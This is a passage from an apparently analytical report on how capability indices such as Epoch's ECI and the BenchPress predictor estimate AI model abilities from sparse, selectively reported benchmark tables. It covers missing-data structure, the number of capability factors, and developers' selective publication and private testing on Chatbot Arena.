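| May 2026, main table | 84 and 133 | 23.3% | 31 | 20 |
| May 2026, at least 15 and 16 | 53 and 53 | 47.6% | 25 | 25 |
| August 2026 | 129 and 253 | 15.0% | 38 | 19 |

The percentage of filled cells is a poor guide to how well a table can support the estimates. The stricter filter doubles that percentage but leaves fewer scores per model. The August table has more scores per model than the main table, even though a lower percentage of its cells are filled. The number of scores per benchmark hardly changed between May and August, because the list of benchmarks grew faster than the list of models. Filtering also has a limit, since no table was left when Zeng and Papailiopoulos required 20 scores per model and 16 per benchmark.

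The main table has 31 scores per model, which puts it between the simulated panels with 20 and 40 observed periods, but it has only 20 scores per benchmark, far below the 100 units per period in those panels. The economists' real panels are also much fuller. Czarnowske and Stammann studied economic growth in 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, with data for 136 countries in an average year and 40 years for an average country. Su and colleagues analysed American state taxes with 2 to 11 per cent of the values missing. The simulations therefore cannot show that the estimators work well on a table as sparse as the one for May 2026.

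In the growth data, 71 of the 175 countries have no missing years. The score table has far smaller shares of complete rows and columns than the theorems for missing blocks require. The largest complete blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos report have 42 models on 4 benchmarks, 11 on 7, 7 on 10, and 6 on 13. The first block contains 168 scores, about 6 per cent of the scores in the table, and the last contains 78.

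With these blocks, the method of Bai and Ng would estimate each model's position from only 4 scores, one for each benchmark used as a complete column. It would estimate the weights of every other benchmark from only 6 scores, one for each model used as a complete row. The two blocks also may not fit together, because the 6 models may not have scores on the same 4 benchmarks as the 42 models.

The complete blocks give some evidence about the rank. After subtracting each benchmark's mean, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two components explained between 91 and 98 per cent of the variance in each block. Small blocks exaggerate such figures. Four benchmarks can have at most four components, so the top two must explain at least half of the variance even if the scores are pure noise. The observed share is well above that minimum, which supports a low rank for popular benchmarks. It is little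 evidence about the rest, because only popular benchmarks are likely to appear in a complete block.

### Overlap between groups of models

A table can have plenty of scores and still not allow some comparisons. Here, models 1 and 2 have scores only on benchmarks A and B, and models 3 and 4 only on C and D:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 10 | 20 | blank | blank |
| Model 2 | 20 | 40 | blank | blank |
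| Model 3 | blank | blank | 30 | 45 |
| Model 4 | blank | blank | 40 | 60 |

With one capability and no errors, the scores fit capabilities of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for models 1 to 4 if C and D have weights of 10 and 15. They fit capabilities of 1, 2, 1.5 and 2 equally well if the weights are 20 and 30. We therefore can't tell from the table whether model 3 is stronger or weaker than model 2.

Software will produce an answer anyway. If EM starts with 0 in every blank, it fits the single factor to the group with the larger scores. It matches the scores of models 3 and 4 exactly, gives models 1 and 2 a capability of 0, and stops with the blanks still at 0. Other starting values can lead to a fit that matches all eight scores, but the relative scale of the two groups then depends on those values.

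One more score is enough to connect the groups. If model 2 scores 20 on benchmark C, the weight of C must be 10, so models 3 and 4 have capabilities of 3 and 4. But any error in this score affects every comparison between the groups. If contamination raises it to 22, the weight of C appears to be 11, and the estimated capabilities of models 3 and 4 fall to 2.7 and 3.6. Testing models 3 and 4 on more benchmarks would not help unless model 1 or 2 was also tested on some of them.

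With r capabilities, the groups can differ in rotation as well as scale. Let λ_i be a model's capability vector as estimated in one group and λ̃_i its vector as estimated in the other. The two descriptions are related by an unknown matrix H with r² entries:

λ̃_i = Hλ_i

A model with enough scores on both sets of benchmarks has a known vector for each set, which gives r equations for H. Determining H completely therefore takes r such models with linearly independent vectors, or r shared benchmarks with linearly independent weights.

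A mixture of the two is less useful than it may seem. With s shared models and q shared benchmarks, neither more than r, the number of entries of H that remain free is

(r − s)(r − q)

For two capabilities, two shared models are enough to determine the link between the groups, but one shared model and one shared benchmark leave one number undetermined. Individual scores can also link the groups. Each score of a model from one group on a benchmark from the other supplies one equation, so r capabilities require at least r² such scores, or one for one capability, four for two and nine for three.

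These minimums assume that scores have no errors and that the shared models differ in their mix of capabilities. If one shared model is twice as good as another at both mathematics and coding, their capability vectors are proportional and count as one. Real models come close to this. In the complete blocks of Zeng and Papailiopoulos, the first component explains 78 to 90 per cent of the variance and the second adds only 6 to 13 per cent. Shared models may therefore determine the scale of general capability quite well but leave a second capability poorly aligned between the groups.

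The May 2026 table is unlikely to split into separate groups, since half of its models share four benchmarks. The links to less popular benchmarks are weaker. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a pair of benchmarks often has only 5 to 12 models in common. With ten shared models, an observed correlation of 0.6 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.89 under the usual normal approximation, so it is hard to tell whether two such benchmarks measure the same thing.

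Old and new models may be connected only through a chain of models released in between, and errors build up along the chain. If each link has an independent error of 10 per cent in its scale, four links have a combined error of about 20 per cent. A test by Zeng and Papailiopoulos is consistent with this. They sorted the models by release date, revealed three scores for each model in the newest third, and predicted those models' other scores. Their predictions were better when they trained on the middle third than when they trained on the oldest third.

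### Scores behind each capability estimate

A well-connected table can still give precise estimates for some models and poor ones for others. If the benchmark weights are known and the errors are independent with variance σ², the capability vector estimated from a model's own scores has the variance

Var(λ̂_i) = σ²(Σ_t d_it f_t f_t')⁻¹

With one capability and the same weight f on every benchmark, the standard error is σ/(f√n_i), where n_i is the model's number of scores. Multiplying by f expresses it in points on a benchmark. If the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, this gives:

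| Scores for the model | Standard error of its expected score |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2 points |
| 15 | 1.3 points |
| 31 | 0.9 points |
| 133 | 0.4 points |

Halving the standard error takes four times as many scores. For two models with 15 scores each, on different benchmarks, the difference between their estimates has a standard error of 1.8 points, so a lead of 3 points would be within the usual 95 per cent margin. A ranking that gives every model the same margin of error would understate the uncertainty for models with few scores.

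Su and colleagues found the same dependence in simulations where the weights also had to be estimated. With random blanks, 100 units and no lagged outcome, the error in the loadings fell from 0.35 to 0.23 to 0.16 as the number of periods rose from 25 to 50 to 100. With 100 periods, doubling the number of units to 200 left the error in the loadings at 0.16 but reduced the error in the factors from 0.16 to 0.12. This agrees with the rates that Bai derived for complete tables.

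With several capabilities, the total number of scores can be misleading. Suppose that mathematics benchmarks depend only on mathematical capability and coding benchmarks only on coding capability, with equal weights and the same 5-point errors. A model with 14 mathematics scores and one coding score would have a standard error of 1.3 points for mathematics and 5 points for coding. Real benchmarks usually depend on both capabilities, but if the proportion is nearly the same in all of them, the matrix in the formula is almost singular and the data can barely separate the two.

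Correlated errors also make a long list of scores less informative. If 30 scores come from six groups of five related benchmarks, and errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average score is three times what it would be with independent errors. The 30 scores are then only as informative as 10 independent ones, and assuming independence would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7.

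The formula also leaves out errors in the benchmark weights. For a benchmark with the minimum of eight scores, a rank-two model has to estimate two weights, and usually a mean, from those eight scores. Errors in these estimates affect the estimated capability of every AI model that took the benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that the errors of their predictor, BenchPress, grew when they hid more of a model's scores and when they hid more of the scores on a benchmark.

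## Capability scores built from public benchmark tables

Analysts of AI scores rarely use the panel estimators themselves, but their methods are closely related. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single capability score, while BenchPress uses a few numbers per model to predict missing scores. Both methods fit only the reported scores. Neither models which scores get reported, so if the panel theorems carry over, both need the pattern of missing scores to be unrelated to the errors.

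### The curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues designed the index around the S-shaped curve introduced earlier. The expected score of model m on benchmark b, as a share of full marks, is

1 / (1 + e^(−α_b(C_m − D_b)))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty and α_b its slope. A model should score 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and the slope determines how quickly scores change around that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems and ARC-AGI of abstract puzzles.

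| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Capability points between expected scores of 20% and 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

Some scores therefore give much more precise estimates of capability than others. Near a score of 50%, one more capability point raises the score by about 2 percentage points on WeirdML and 5 on ARC-AGI. If a score in that range is off by 10 percentage points, the capability estimated from it alone is off by about 5 points on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI. Near 0% or 100%, both curves are almost flat, so models with very different capabilities can get nearly the same score.

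The 1,324 scores in the original fit cover 179 models and 38 benchmarks and fill 19 per cent of the table. There are about 7 scores per model and 35 per benchmark, whereas the main BenchPress table has 31 per model and 20 per benchmark. Going by the rates for complete tables, Epoch's data should therefore give better estimates for benchmarks than for individual models. Once the scale is fixed, the fit has 253 free parameters, or about one for every five scores.

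Ho and colleagues found these numbers by least squares, starting with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity that the earlier version of the index minimised:

Σ (predicted score − observed score)² + 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) · [Σ_b (α_b² + D_b²) + Σ_m C_m²]

M is the number of models and B is the number of benchmarks. The first sum includes only reported scores. The second part is a mild penalty that discourages extreme values and makes the fitting easier. For 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the penalty's multiplier is about 0.0004.

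### From least squares to probabilities

Epoch has since changed how it fits the curve. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry says the new version gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models. A Bayesian model starts with a probability distribution, called a prior, for each unknown number and updates it with the data. Epoch gives capability and difficulty wide, flat priors, so the benchmark scores almost entirely determine the estimates. For each AI model, Epoch publishes the mean of the updated capability distribution and the interval from its 5th to 95th percentile.

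The new version also allows for different amounts of noise. If μ is the expected score and σ_b the noise level of the benchmark, the standard deviation of a score is

2σ_b√(μ(1 − μ))

With σ_b = 0.1, a score has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50 per cent, and 6 points when it is 90 per cent. Least squares, by contrast, gives a 10-point error the same weight at every expected score and on every benchmark.

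Epoch assumes that scores follow a beta distribution between 0 and 1, excluding the endpoints, so it changes perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001 before fitting. Tim H (2026) draws attention to this step in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*. Under Epoch's formula with σ_b = 0.1, recording a perfect score as 0.9999 instead of 0.999 triples the likelihood ratio favouring an expected score of 97% over one of 95%, although the model's answers are the same. The arbitrary choice of replacement value can therefore raise the estimated capability of a model with several perfect scores.

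The intervals for individual models can be several points wide. In Epoch AI's data on frontier models, OpenAI's o1-mini is estimated at 136.6, with an interval from 133.0 to 138.0, and OpenAI's later o3 at 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. The difference between these two models is much larger than either interval, but many neighbouring models in a ranking are only a point or two apart. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, so o1-mini's interval covers about four months of progress.

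Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no intervals because Epoch fixes their values at 130 and 150, even though their capabilities aren't known exactly. The other models' intervals describe their positions relative to these two, so unusually lucky scores for GPT-5 would shift the rest of the scale.

### Which scores enter the index

Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks. It runs some of them itself, takes results for others from independent leaderboards and benchmark authors, and fills in older benchmarks from developers' reports. It looks for benchmarks that are diverse, widely used, economically valuable and not yet too easy. It excludes chess-style ratings because the curve only works with scores between 0 and 1.

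The index includes a model only if at least four of its normalised scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Ho and colleagues used a simpler rule, dropping models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this requirement, most estimates hardly changed, but more models were estimated to be implausibly strong or weak.

The newer rule removes models whose scores are nearly all on the flat parts of the curve. Because the rule uses reported scores, chance can decide whether a borderline model is included. A strong model with expected scores just above 0.9 may qualify only because one score happened to be low, which would also make its estimated capability slightly too low. Epoch limits this bias by keeping all of a qualifying model's scores. Removing every score above 0.9 would have been worse, because it would select on the error in each cell.

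Where a model had results under several evaluation settings, Ho and colleagues kept the highest one, which could also push estimates upward. This makes sense if the aim is to measure what a model can do under the best available conditions. But if two settings are equally good and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, the higher score is on average 2.8 points too high. With three settings, the excess is 4.2 points. Models tested often would gain more from this rule than models tested once.

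Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may choose scores that make their models look good. Its main safeguard is to add its own results and those of independent leaderboards, which appear whether they are good or bad. Publication of these scores does not depend on the error, as the theorems require, but the fit combines them with developers' scores. If a model has four scores of each kind, all equally informative, and selection has inflated the developer's four by 5 points, the average is still inflated by 2.5 points.

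Missing scores should be less of a problem when their absence depends on a model's general capability. Epoch's flat priors leave each model's capability almost unrestricted, much as the panel estimators do, so testing strong models more often should not by itself distort the scale. Using a single capability number for each model is a greater risk, because it leaves coding strength in the error term, and developers of strong coding models may publish more coding scores.

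### How well the index holds up

Ho and colleagues checked whether their results depended on their modelling choices. Replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line clipped at 0% and 100% barely changed the fit. The S-curve explained 86.4% of the variance in scores, and the clipped line explained 86.8%. The S-curve's mean squared error corresponds to a typical miss of about 10 percentage points, so a capability estimate can be useful for comparing models and still predict an individual score poorly.

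They also repeated the estimate 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of frontier growth was 0.54 capability units a year on their original scale, close to the 0.55 from the full data, and 95 per cent of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that anchors the scale also made little difference. These results are stronger evidence for the long-run trend than for the position of any one model, which may depend on a handful of scores.

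Another check compared the capability estimates with models' time horizons, which come from outside the table. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes people. The estimates explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Individual benchmarks explained a median of 62 per cent across the 18 with enough data. FrontierMath explained 97 per cent, but with only about ten models. The index seems to measure something that matters beyond its own benchmarks, although the index and the time horizon both rise with a model's release date.

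To test whether developers optimise for certain benchmarks or report them selectively, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that a major developer had reported at least once with ten that none had reported. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the usual rate. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences this large, with an average p-value of 0.22. The result is weak evidence either way, since a test with 19 benchmarks could easily miss a real effect, and a benchmark counts as reported even if most of its scores come from independent evaluators.

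Ho and colleagues also tested whether the method could detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data, it usually detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none. They discarded scores close to 0% or 100% and gave each simulated model scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, so the simulations do not show how the method would perform if developers withheld disappointing results.

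New benchmarks often have few high scores, so their difficulty is uncertain and probably overestimated. The method also uses total scores rather than answers to individual questions, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would nearly double its weight without adding information.

### The BenchPress method

Zeng and Papailiopoulos designed BenchPress for a different purpose: to predict a model's scores on benchmarks it has not taken. The method therefore does not need to scale or name the capabilities. It has four steps.

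1. It applies the logit transform, ln(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. Going from 50 to 55 adds 0.20 on the new scale, while going from 90 to 95 adds 0.75. This reflects how hard it is to gain points near the top of a test. Scores that are not percentages, such as chess-style ratings, stay as they are.
2. It standardises each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, using the scores available for training.
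3. It fits a general level, an offset for each model, an offset for each benchmark, and a rank-two product by alternating least squares.
4. It reverses the first two steps to turn the predictions back into ordinary scores.

The prediction in the third step is

x̂_it = x̄ + (x̄_i − x̄) + (x̄_t − x̄) + λ_i'f_t

where x̄ is the average of all transformed scores, x̄_i the average for model i and x̄_t the average for benchmark t. BenchPress computes the averages first and then fits λ_i and f_t to what is left, with a penalty of 0.1 on their squared size. To reduce the effect of bad starting values, it averages the results from several random starts.

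That penalty amounts to the nuclear-norm penalty in Soft-Impute with ν = 0.1. Under the panel theory, ν should exceed the noise's largest singular value, which would be far greater than 0.1 in a standardised table of this size. BenchPress therefore relies on the rank limit to keep noise out, and the penalty mainly stabilises the regressions.

Standardisation has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so x̄ and x̄_t are zero and the formula's prediction reduces to x̄_i + λ_i'f_t. The method therefore describes each model with three numbers, an average and two capabilities, even though Zeng and Papailiopoulos call the table effectively rank two.

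The average x̄_i also depends on which other models have scores on the same benchmarks. Suppose only the strongest models have scores on a hard test. A model with a typical score among them gets 0 after standardisation, but might get +1 on an easy test that weak models also took. A strong model with scores mostly on hard tests would then have a low average. The rank-two term can correct this, but the correction must be estimated from the same incomplete table.

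The table's rules favour developers' figures. When several sources give a score for the same cell, Zeng and Papailiopoulos prefer the release announcement, then other developer documents, then leaderboards. They keep one setting per model, typically the one its developer emphasises. They also note that popular models and popular benchmarks are over-represented, which violates the random-sampling assumption behind the standard guarantees for filling in tables.

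### How accurately BenchPress predicts scores

To choose the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores at random and compared 84 combinations of transforms and predictors, with about 20,000 predictions per combination. BenchPress had a median error of 4.6 points, though a few of its errors were very large. Regressions on related benchmarks or models were almost as accurate, at 4.64 to 4.67 points, but they left at least 14 per cent of the hidden scores without a prediction.

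A language model can do about as well from the same numbers. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict each hidden score. Its median error was 4.7 points when they concealed the names of models and benchmarks, and 3.5 when they showed them. The names may have helped GPT-5.5 use information about what the benchmarks measure, or reproduce published results it had memorized. Memorization would make the comparison unfair, and the test can't separate the two explanations.

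Predicting a new model is harder because its row is empty at first. For 27 models released between the start of 2025's reasoning boom and GPT-5.1, Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained BenchPress only on earlier models and then revealed a few scores for the new one:

| Scores revealed | Median error, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9.20 |
| 5 | 4.83 |
| 10 | 2.57 |

Part of the improvement comes from the measure, which counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. For a model with 31 scores, revealing ten adds ten zeros, so the median of all 31 errors is the sixth-smallest of the 21 errors on hidden scores. With five revealed, it is the eleventh-smallest of 26. The median error of 4.83 points is therefore somewhat lower than the typical error on a hidden score, and the median of 2.57 points is much lower.

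The same convention affects the search for benchmarks worth running. Revealing every model's available scores on five selected benchmarks gives a median error of 3.93 points over the table, or 4.55 if the selection is limited to cheap benchmarks. Up to 16 per cent of the cells are revealed scores, which count as zero error by construction. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used the same table to select the benchmarks and to measure the error, and they warn against reading the result as a forecast for other tables. Random choices did clearly worse at every number of benchmarks, which suggests that the choice of benchmarks matters.

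For rankings, they looked at pairs of models on the same benchmark with at least one of the two scores hidden:

| True difference between the scores | Correct order |
|---|---|
| Any difference | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 92.1% |

Pairs of models with close scores lower the overall accuracy. Pairs at least five points apart make up 77 per cent of the total, so the remaining pairs would need an accuracy of only about 56 per cent to produce the overall result. This estimate is approximate because the percentages are medians over benchmarks. BenchPress is therefore little better than chance at predicting which of two models scores higher when they are within five points of each other.

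All these tests hide published scores, so they don't measure accuracy on unpublished ones. Hiding scores at random is also a fairly easy test, because a model whose score on one mathematics contest is hidden often still has scores on others. When Lin and Lin hid whole families of related benchmarks, the best factor method beat a standardised average by only 0.05 in rank correlation.

### The evidence for two capabilities

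Zeng and Papailiopoulos give two reasons for choosing rank two. First, Soft-Impute predicted hidden scores best with two factors, on both the raw and the logit scale, and became less accurate with more. The result was the same on the logit scale when they predicted newer models' scores from those of older models. Second, two components explain more than 90 per cent of the variance in the complete blocks, although these blocks are small and consist mostly of popular benchmarks.

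The best rank for prediction may also be lower than the true number of capabilities, because including a real third capability would make predictions worse if the error from estimating it exceeded the benefit. A rank-two table of this size has 430 free parameters, about one for every six scores, while a rank-three table has 642, about one for every four. Two factors can therefore be useful in held-out tests even if models have more than two abilities.

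The first factor is clearly related to general strength. Its weights range from 0.042 to 0.097, and each would be 0.087 if all 133 benchmarks contributed equally. Zeng and Papailiopoulos computed these weights after filling in the missing scores, which could make the benchmarks look more alike, so they repeated the check using only reported scores. In that check, 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with the factor.

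The second factor is harder to interpret. It has long-context and coding tests at one end and agentic search and competition mathematics at the other. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Zhang and colleagues that relates this factor to how much a model has trained on tasks like those in a benchmark. If so, the factor would reflect both preparation for tests and ability, either of which can help predict scores.

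### Factor analyses of nearly complete tables

Several early studies avoided blanks by starting with models that had all taken the same tests, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos recount. In 2023, Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, a standard collection of evaluations, and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found one dominant factor that explained 85 per cent of the variance. The same year, Ruan and colleagues derived a few capabilities from a fixed set of standard benchmarks and used them to predict performance on other tasks.

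These studies found different numbers of factors, partly because they used different data. Bai and Ng's criteria became precise in simulations when both dimensions of the table exceeded 40, and neither of the first two tables is that large. In a 29 by 27 table, each extra factor would have to remove about 21 per cent of the remaining squared error to meet the criterion given earlier. A weak capability that affected only two or three tasks would be unlikely to do so.

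Later analyses include many more models, but even with more than 4,000, Hardy and colleagues found no set of abilities that explained all the relations between test questions. It is also unclear what a dominant factor measures, since Kearns interprets it as a proxy for model size.

A leaderboard that runs every submitted model on every test has no missing scores, but selection may remain because people choose which models to submit. Most such tables consist of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and many of these are variants of the same few base models. The models' errors may be correlated across rows, and a factor that separates open-weight models may not separate the closed models at the frontier.

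### One general factor or several

Strong correlations between different kinds of benchmark favour a single factor. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. If each score were the sum of a general part, a category part and a part specific to the benchmark, the general part would account for about 68 per cent of the variance, the category part for 11 per cent and the specific part for 21 per cent. The calculation is crude, because the two medians involve different pairs of benchmarks and some pairs had only five models in common. Still, it suggests that a general factor explains most of the variance and that categories explain some of the rest.

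Epoch's own specialised indices show what a single number can miss. They keep the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and re-estimate each model's capability from benchmarks in one domain. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compares two frontier models this way:

| | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
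| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

Astra leads in general capability but trails in software engineering, so no single ordering of the two models fits both columns. The differences are small, however, and a specialised index can rest on as few as two suitable benchmarks, the minimum Epoch requires in a domain. Epoch calculates each interval by repeatedly resampling a model's scores with replacement. When a model has only two scores, half of those samples contain the same score twice, so the interval gives only a rough idea of the uncertainty.

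Epoch rescales each specialised index to grow at the same overall pace as the general index, so the indices cannot show whether mathematics is advancing faster than coding. They can still show that one developer's models are stronger in a domain than their general capability would suggest. Models built for a narrow purpose may get a low general score despite excelling at that purpose.

The extra factors matter more when the models being compared have similar general capability. Suppose general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points across a table that spans several years, and coding ability varies independently by another 3 points. General capability then accounts for 92 per cent of the variance in coding strength. Among the leading models of a single month, general capability might vary by only 2 points, and its share would fall to 31 per cent if the coding variation stayed the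 same. A one-factor index can therefore describe years of progress well but be a poor guide to which current model writes the best code.

The first factor can account for a large share of the variation in scores even if no single ability underlies them. Newer models tend to be trained with more computing power, better data and better methods, which can improve many separate skills at once. In a table that mixes old and new models, skills that improve together will look like one factor. One number may be enough to track that improvement over time, but explaining the differences between models of the same age usually takes more than one.

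### An index in a debate about pacing AI

Capability indices have also entered the discussion about how fast AI companies should move. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Developers would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), Anthropic's reply, presents the company's own loss curve and compares loss with capability scores. Kaplan considers loss a valuable research tool but warns that it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.

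Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists more of the values from Kaplan's article. The last column below shows Ho and colleagues' original estimates, converted to Epoch's current scale.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index | Original estimates, rescaled |
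|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 | 141 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 | 147 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but a lower capability score than o1 and o3. The two sets of capability estimates agree closely, but they are not independent. According to *Epoch AI*, an outside summary of the organisation's work, Anthropic adapted Epoch's code and took the data for most of its roughly 300 models from Epoch's public dataset. Anthropic also added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models have results on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

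The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 is far larger than the intervals Epoch gives for such models, so Kaplan's argument about loss does not depend on a precise scale. Smaller differences need more care to interpret. oaoage also lists scores of 130, 133 and 140 for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet with nearly equal loss, and the 3-point gap between the first two is about as wide as a single model's interval.

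An index used to set a limit would need stronger safeguards than one used in an argument. Developers who want to look capable have a reason to withhold low scores, but developers approaching a limit would have a reason to withhold high ones. Selection on the error would then make their models look weaker than they are. Kaplan favours several measures over a single limit. According to oaoage, Anthropic plans to track overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research.

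## Which scores developers publish and which they leave out

Developers seldom explain why they report some benchmarks and not others, and outsiders rarely know which tests a company ran before a release. Outsiders can study only what developers publish and one leaderboard where researchers observed private tests.

### Benchmarks in release announcements

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark mentioned in the announcements of 139 models that 11 leading developers released in 2025. The developers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral. Baack and colleagues merged different names for the same test and counted several sizes of one model as a single release. They left out model cards (the technical documents that accompany a model) and research papers because they wanted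 to know what developers show the general public. They found 231 benchmarks in total, and 27 of the releases mentioned none.

| Number using the benchmark | Share of benchmarks, counting developers | Share of benchmarks, counting releases |
|---|---|---|
| One | 63.2% | 38.5% |
| Two | 13.0% | 13.4% |
| Three | 10.0% | 12.6% |
| Four or more | 13.8% | 35.5% |

A quarter of the benchmarks (57 of 231) appear in several releases, but always from the same developer. Reporting habits like this fill a score table in blocks, where one developer's models have scores in columns that are blank for most other models.

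The most common benchmark, the 2025 edition of an American mathematics competition called AIME, appears in only 46.8 per cent of the announcements. The tenth most common appears in 24.5 per cent and the fifteenth in 16 per cent. If developers chose benchmarks independently, two announcements would both include AIME 2025 about 22 per cent of the time, and would both include the fifteenth benchmark less than 3 per cent of the time. The pool of scores behind BenchPress is just as scattered. Zeng and Papailiopoulos dropped 171 of its 304 distinct benchmarks because they had too few scores.

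Baack and colleagues argue that developers use benchmarks in announcements more to tell a story of progress than to provide standard measurements. The counts of benchmark mentions fit that reading, but they would also fit a field in which tests go out of date quickly and companies build different products. The dataset lists only the benchmarks that developers highlighted, so the counts can't show whether a developer never ran an omitted benchmark, put the result in a model card, or saw the score and decided not to publish it.

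Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, shows how few scores may be available to compare across models. Its short profiles of major releases give SWE-bench Verified scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They give a score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, only for Claude, and a leaderboard position only for Gemini.

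Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for safety or bias among the 231 in the announcements. They note that developers usually put such results in model cards, so developers may still have run the tests. But Stanford HAI cites research which found that developers' reporting on bias and environmental impact is often sparse and declining.

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operators use the votes to rate each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models from 42 providers, and found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to release.

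The evidence for private testing comes mainly from 5,800 battles collected from Arena between January and March 2025. They included 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta tested its 27 in March, just before it released Llama 4, and had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. These counts are probably too low, since the sample covers only three months. A company could see the ratings of its private models and did not have to publish them.

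Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that Arena showed one of their models to users less often than rival commercial models.

In an experiment on the live site, they also submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model under different names. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

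LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It correctly pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap. Each rating has a margin of about 20 points, so a difference of 17 is unremarkable. But this doesn't answer the concern about selection. A company that kept the copy rated 1,069 and discarded the one rated 1,052 would be selecting purely on rating error, because the two copies were the same model.

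The size of the effect is less certain. Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests many versions and keeps the best. They report a gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replied that their plot depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions vary. It ran its own simulation with identical versions and real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It added that even this gain fades as new votes come in after the release.

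An 11-point gain can still change the ranking at the top of the leaderboard. Stanford HAI reports that in March 2026 the best models from Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI had ratings of 1,503, 1,495, 1,494 and 1,481. Another 11 points would have moved Google's model from third place to first.

*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from Arena's operators, gives two possible reasons why the best of several versions has a high rating. It may have been lucky with its votes, or it may really be better. The note argues that only luck causes bias, and that helping companies find their best version is part of a benchmark's job. This argument is reasonable if the aim is to find the model that Arena's users like most, but it is incomplete for estimating general capability, because a version may win by suiting those users especially well without being better at anything else. In the factor model,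 this advantage is part of the error, and new votes will not remove it.

Singh and colleagues show that such an advantage is possible. They trained versions of a model with different shares of Arena data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts modelled on Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70 per cent increased the win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent, while scores on other tasks improved little. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be quite different.

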